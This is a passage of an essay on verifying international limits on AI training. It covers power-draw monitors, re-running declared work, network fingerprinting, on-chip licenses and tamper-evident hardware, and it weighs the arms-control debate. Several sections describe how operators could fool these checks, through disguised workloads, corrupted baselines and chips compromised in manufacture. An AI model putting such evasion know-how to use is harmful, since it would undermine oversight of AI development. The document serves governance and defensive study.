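Classifiers like these learn from examples of forbidden work, so they may miss work disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that differed from it. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed into declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

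The monitor depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted task, constant alarms will alert them to the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors have to control what the chip does while they record. At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's test, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That estimate is weak because the rate comes from a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised them together, as they would in a large training run. The test used only one chip and a model with 168 million weights.

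One meter for a whole site would be simpler to install and protect. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange corrections, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a simulated meter that takes at least two readings a second. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way within a day. In small experiments, the disguise also made training take roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data center, and other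 equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

### How much work a power reading can miss

Power readings are better at revealing what kind of work chips are doing than how much. The relationship is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An inspector with a meter knows only the total energy used. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

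In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. They calculated the maximum amount of hidden computation that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case it was 116 percent, which is possible because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the kind used to define capacity. A deliberately disguised workload hid at least 41 percent. The maximum fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector could also re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and other restrictions applied.

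At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same share could still amount to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work over 90 days, more than four times the European threshold. This is an upper limit, and a real operator might not get near it.

### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer keeps the training data, the program and copies of the weights saved at intervals. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved copy. To keep the developer from changing the records later, the inspector receives a hash of each copy when the chips save it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file changes but doesn't reveal the contents.

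As with a count of chips, 300 random checks would very probably expose a developer who had lied about 1 percent of the intervals. In a run with 10,000 intervals, those checks would take 3 percent as much computation as the run itself.

Re-running a declared computation may not reproduce its results exactly, even if the operator was honest, because chips round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. If inspectors have to accept near matches, a cheater can exploit the leeway. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences disappear for inference if the operator records details such as the chip model, software versions and number of requests processed together. A program running on ordinary processors could then predict the exact results of calculations on four types of Nvidia chip, which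 would let inspectors require an exact match.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, notes that making training repeatable can increase its cost or change how it runs. In principle, a developer could avoid re-runs by supplying a cryptographic proof that it did the calculation correctly, but such proofs still take a lot of computation for large models. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), secure areas inside chips are fast but require trust in the manufacturer, while replaying samples takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance.

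Re-running declared work confirms that it happened, but it can't rule out other work. To check for that, inspectors could compare the computation the chips could have done with the work they have verified, much like a material balance for uranium. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the verified work totals 2.5 × 10^25, then 6 × 10^24 is unaccounted for, and the chips may have been idle or training something else. Like the uranium balance, this account has measurement errors. If the chips can reach 45 percent of their peak, the unexplained amount rises to about 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run at the European threshold.

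Monitoring a data center's network connections would make it harder to use the results of hidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It would hash all the data passing through, and inspectors could later ask the operator to produce the data behind any hash. A secret training run could still take place, but its owner could not send the weights out over these connections without leaving a record that inspectors could ask about. The scheme would also need guards or cameras to ensure that there were no other connections and that nobody carried a drive out of the building. The device exists only as a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

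### Meters and locks inside the chip

A meter inside each chip could count its operations directly, which would give inspectors the figure that compute thresholds use. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined operator. A meter also measures only the amount of work, so inspectors would need other evidence to learn what the work was for.

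*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which would put a second processor, called a guarantee processor, beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could issue a signed statement that, for example, a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. It could also block work that broke the rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), manufacturers could add the guarantee processor to future AI chips as a separate small chip or build it into another part.

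Hardware licenses are the closest AI equivalent of permissive action links. A chip would periodically need a new digitally signed license and would stop or slow down without one. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when the license expires. Another design spreads 10,000 small locks across the chip, using less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. Such a license limits how long a chip can run or how much it can do, but the owner can still choose what to use it for.

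Licenses would also give whoever issued them a great deal of power. The IAEA cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely, and countries that import chips would probably object if the US government could disable them. One answer is to require approval from several governments, much as launching a nuclear weapon can require two people. Ansari rates that idea speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens if one government fails to respond.

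In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had yet manufactured the guarantee processor or the small locks, or tested them against physical attack. The working prototypes from 2026 are software and sensors outside the chip, and researchers have tested them on one to eight chips at a time.

As a last resort for monitored sites, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting the power. This is the closest equivalent to sealing a container of uranium, because a chip can't compute without power and a simple meter can show that the power is off. But the owner loses all the useful work the chips would have done, which is the main reason to develop the other methods.

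### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods on a four-step scale: usable now, needing only engineering work, needing research, and speculative. Ansari also considers how well each would suit a treaty among many countries. The ratings for the main methods of checking chip use are:

| Method | Readiness | Suitability for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | Strong |
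| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Strong |
| Classifying workloads | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Partial |
| Proving or re-running declared training | Needs research | Strong |
| Meters inside chips | Needs research | Strong |
| Guarantee processors | Needs research | Strong |
| Hardware off-switches | Needs research | Strong |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. The methods in the first two rows are exceptions, so a treaty could start with inspectors and power meters while engineers worked on the rest. These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and the 2026 power experiments have already made classifying workloads look more feasible.

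Ansari relays an estimate that mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy. On that schedule, they would be widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034 if work started now. Deployment might go faster. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would make up only 16 percent of capacity after two years. But those older chips could still train models, so inspectors would have to monitor them in other ways.

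### Tamper-evident hardware

An owner can keep a chip in a laboratory indefinitely, so no manufacturer can promise that a lock or meter will resist every attack. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't need to be perfect. Against companies and criminal groups, it has to make cheating cost more than obeying the rules. Against a state with the best laboratories, it is enough if interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. IAEA seals work the same way, since anyone can cut the wire but the damage shows.

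A state may be able to alter one chip, but Ansari thinks altering thousands one by one would be too expensive even for the most capable governments. A state might do better by compromising chips during manufacture. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes placing international observers in the factories and taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If 3,200 chips were compromised, enough for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 16 were compromised, the chance would be less than 2 percent. Testers would also have to recognize the fault in any compromised chip they sampled.

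Tamper-evidence is much less useful for protecting model weights. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that extracting a powerful model might require compromising only one device. Inspectors might find the damage at their next visit, but by then the weights could already have been copied elsewhere. Late discovery can still help enforce a training limit, because governments can penalize the cheater and shut down the site before the next run.

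### The secrecy problem

Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn things its owner wants to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A state has to see enough of its rival's activities to know whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would reassure one side without endangering the other, and often there is no such level.

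*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Daley's historical example is the early 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept rather than findings from seismology, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

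Daley argues that better technology may not solve the problem for AI, because analysis that finds more cheating in the same data also reveals more secrets. If governments respond by limiting what inspectors collect, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley's agreement also depends on both countries valuing advance warning. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring.

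The power experiments give Daley some support. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights, so inspectors could use their probes to spy. But Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest a way to limit the risk. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of measurements 256-fold, and the simulated site meter needed only two readings a second. Inspectors could agree to use instruments too slow to pick up much else. Future analysis might extract more from these slow readings, so the agreement would also have to limit how long inspectors could keep them.

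Arms-control inspectors have worked under similar restrictions. The START treaties let the host country cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Physicists have also built detectors that measure a warhead's radiation but display only whether it passes a test. It is harder to convince both sides that the detector does nothing else.

The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would not require both sides to trust any single processor. Inspectors would receive only hashes, and a passive splitter in the optical cable would give the operator a copy of everything sent to them. Any re-run would take place in a separate facility where the inspectors could not see the data. For guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest either an open design that rival countries develop together or two processors in each device, one from each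 bloc, that lock the device if their outputs disagree.

Such designs can reduce how much an inspection reveals, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. If the best available checks could miss hidden work equal to 5.9 percent of a site's capacity, engineers might be able to lower that figure. Deciding whether it was low enough would be a political judgment, as was the choice between three and seven inspections in 1963.

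### Would an agreement favor cheaters?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not seek an agreement with China. They expect American law to force American companies to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies don't. They also think a slowdown would help China catch up in advanced models and chips, where it is behind. They would rather the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking tools and skilled people.

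They also call meaningful verification against a hostile government "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with no change an inspector could see. According to a footnote, Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this claim, and the authors then edited it. The example is a good objection to a treaty that tries to ban particular uses of a model, but a weaker one to limits on training, which leaves traces in power use. Their own policy faces a similar problem, since it depends on tracking chips and they describe current enforcement as leaky.

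The argument about unequal compliance is harder to answer. If checks are weak, a country whose courts enforce treaties does give up more than one that can cheat quietly, which is a reason to insist on strong checks before accepting strict limits. An agreement could also begin with advance warning of large runs, as Daley suggests. An honest country would then lose less if the other side cheated.

Baker was more hopeful in 2023, arguing that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI agreements would be no greater than those already managed in nuclear arms control. Nuclear inspectors also had to deal with secretive governments and technology with both civilian and military uses. Baker has since co-written the two 2026 studies of power readings with Kimpson and Graham. They make his conclusion more plausible for large training runs, though one of them also found that a great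 deal of work could be hidden from checks that rely on power readings alone.

Baker considers whether inspectors could detect cheating, while Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that governments would act on what inspectors found. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. The other parties knew about the violations but lacked the political will to enforce the treaty, so better monitoring would not have led them to act.
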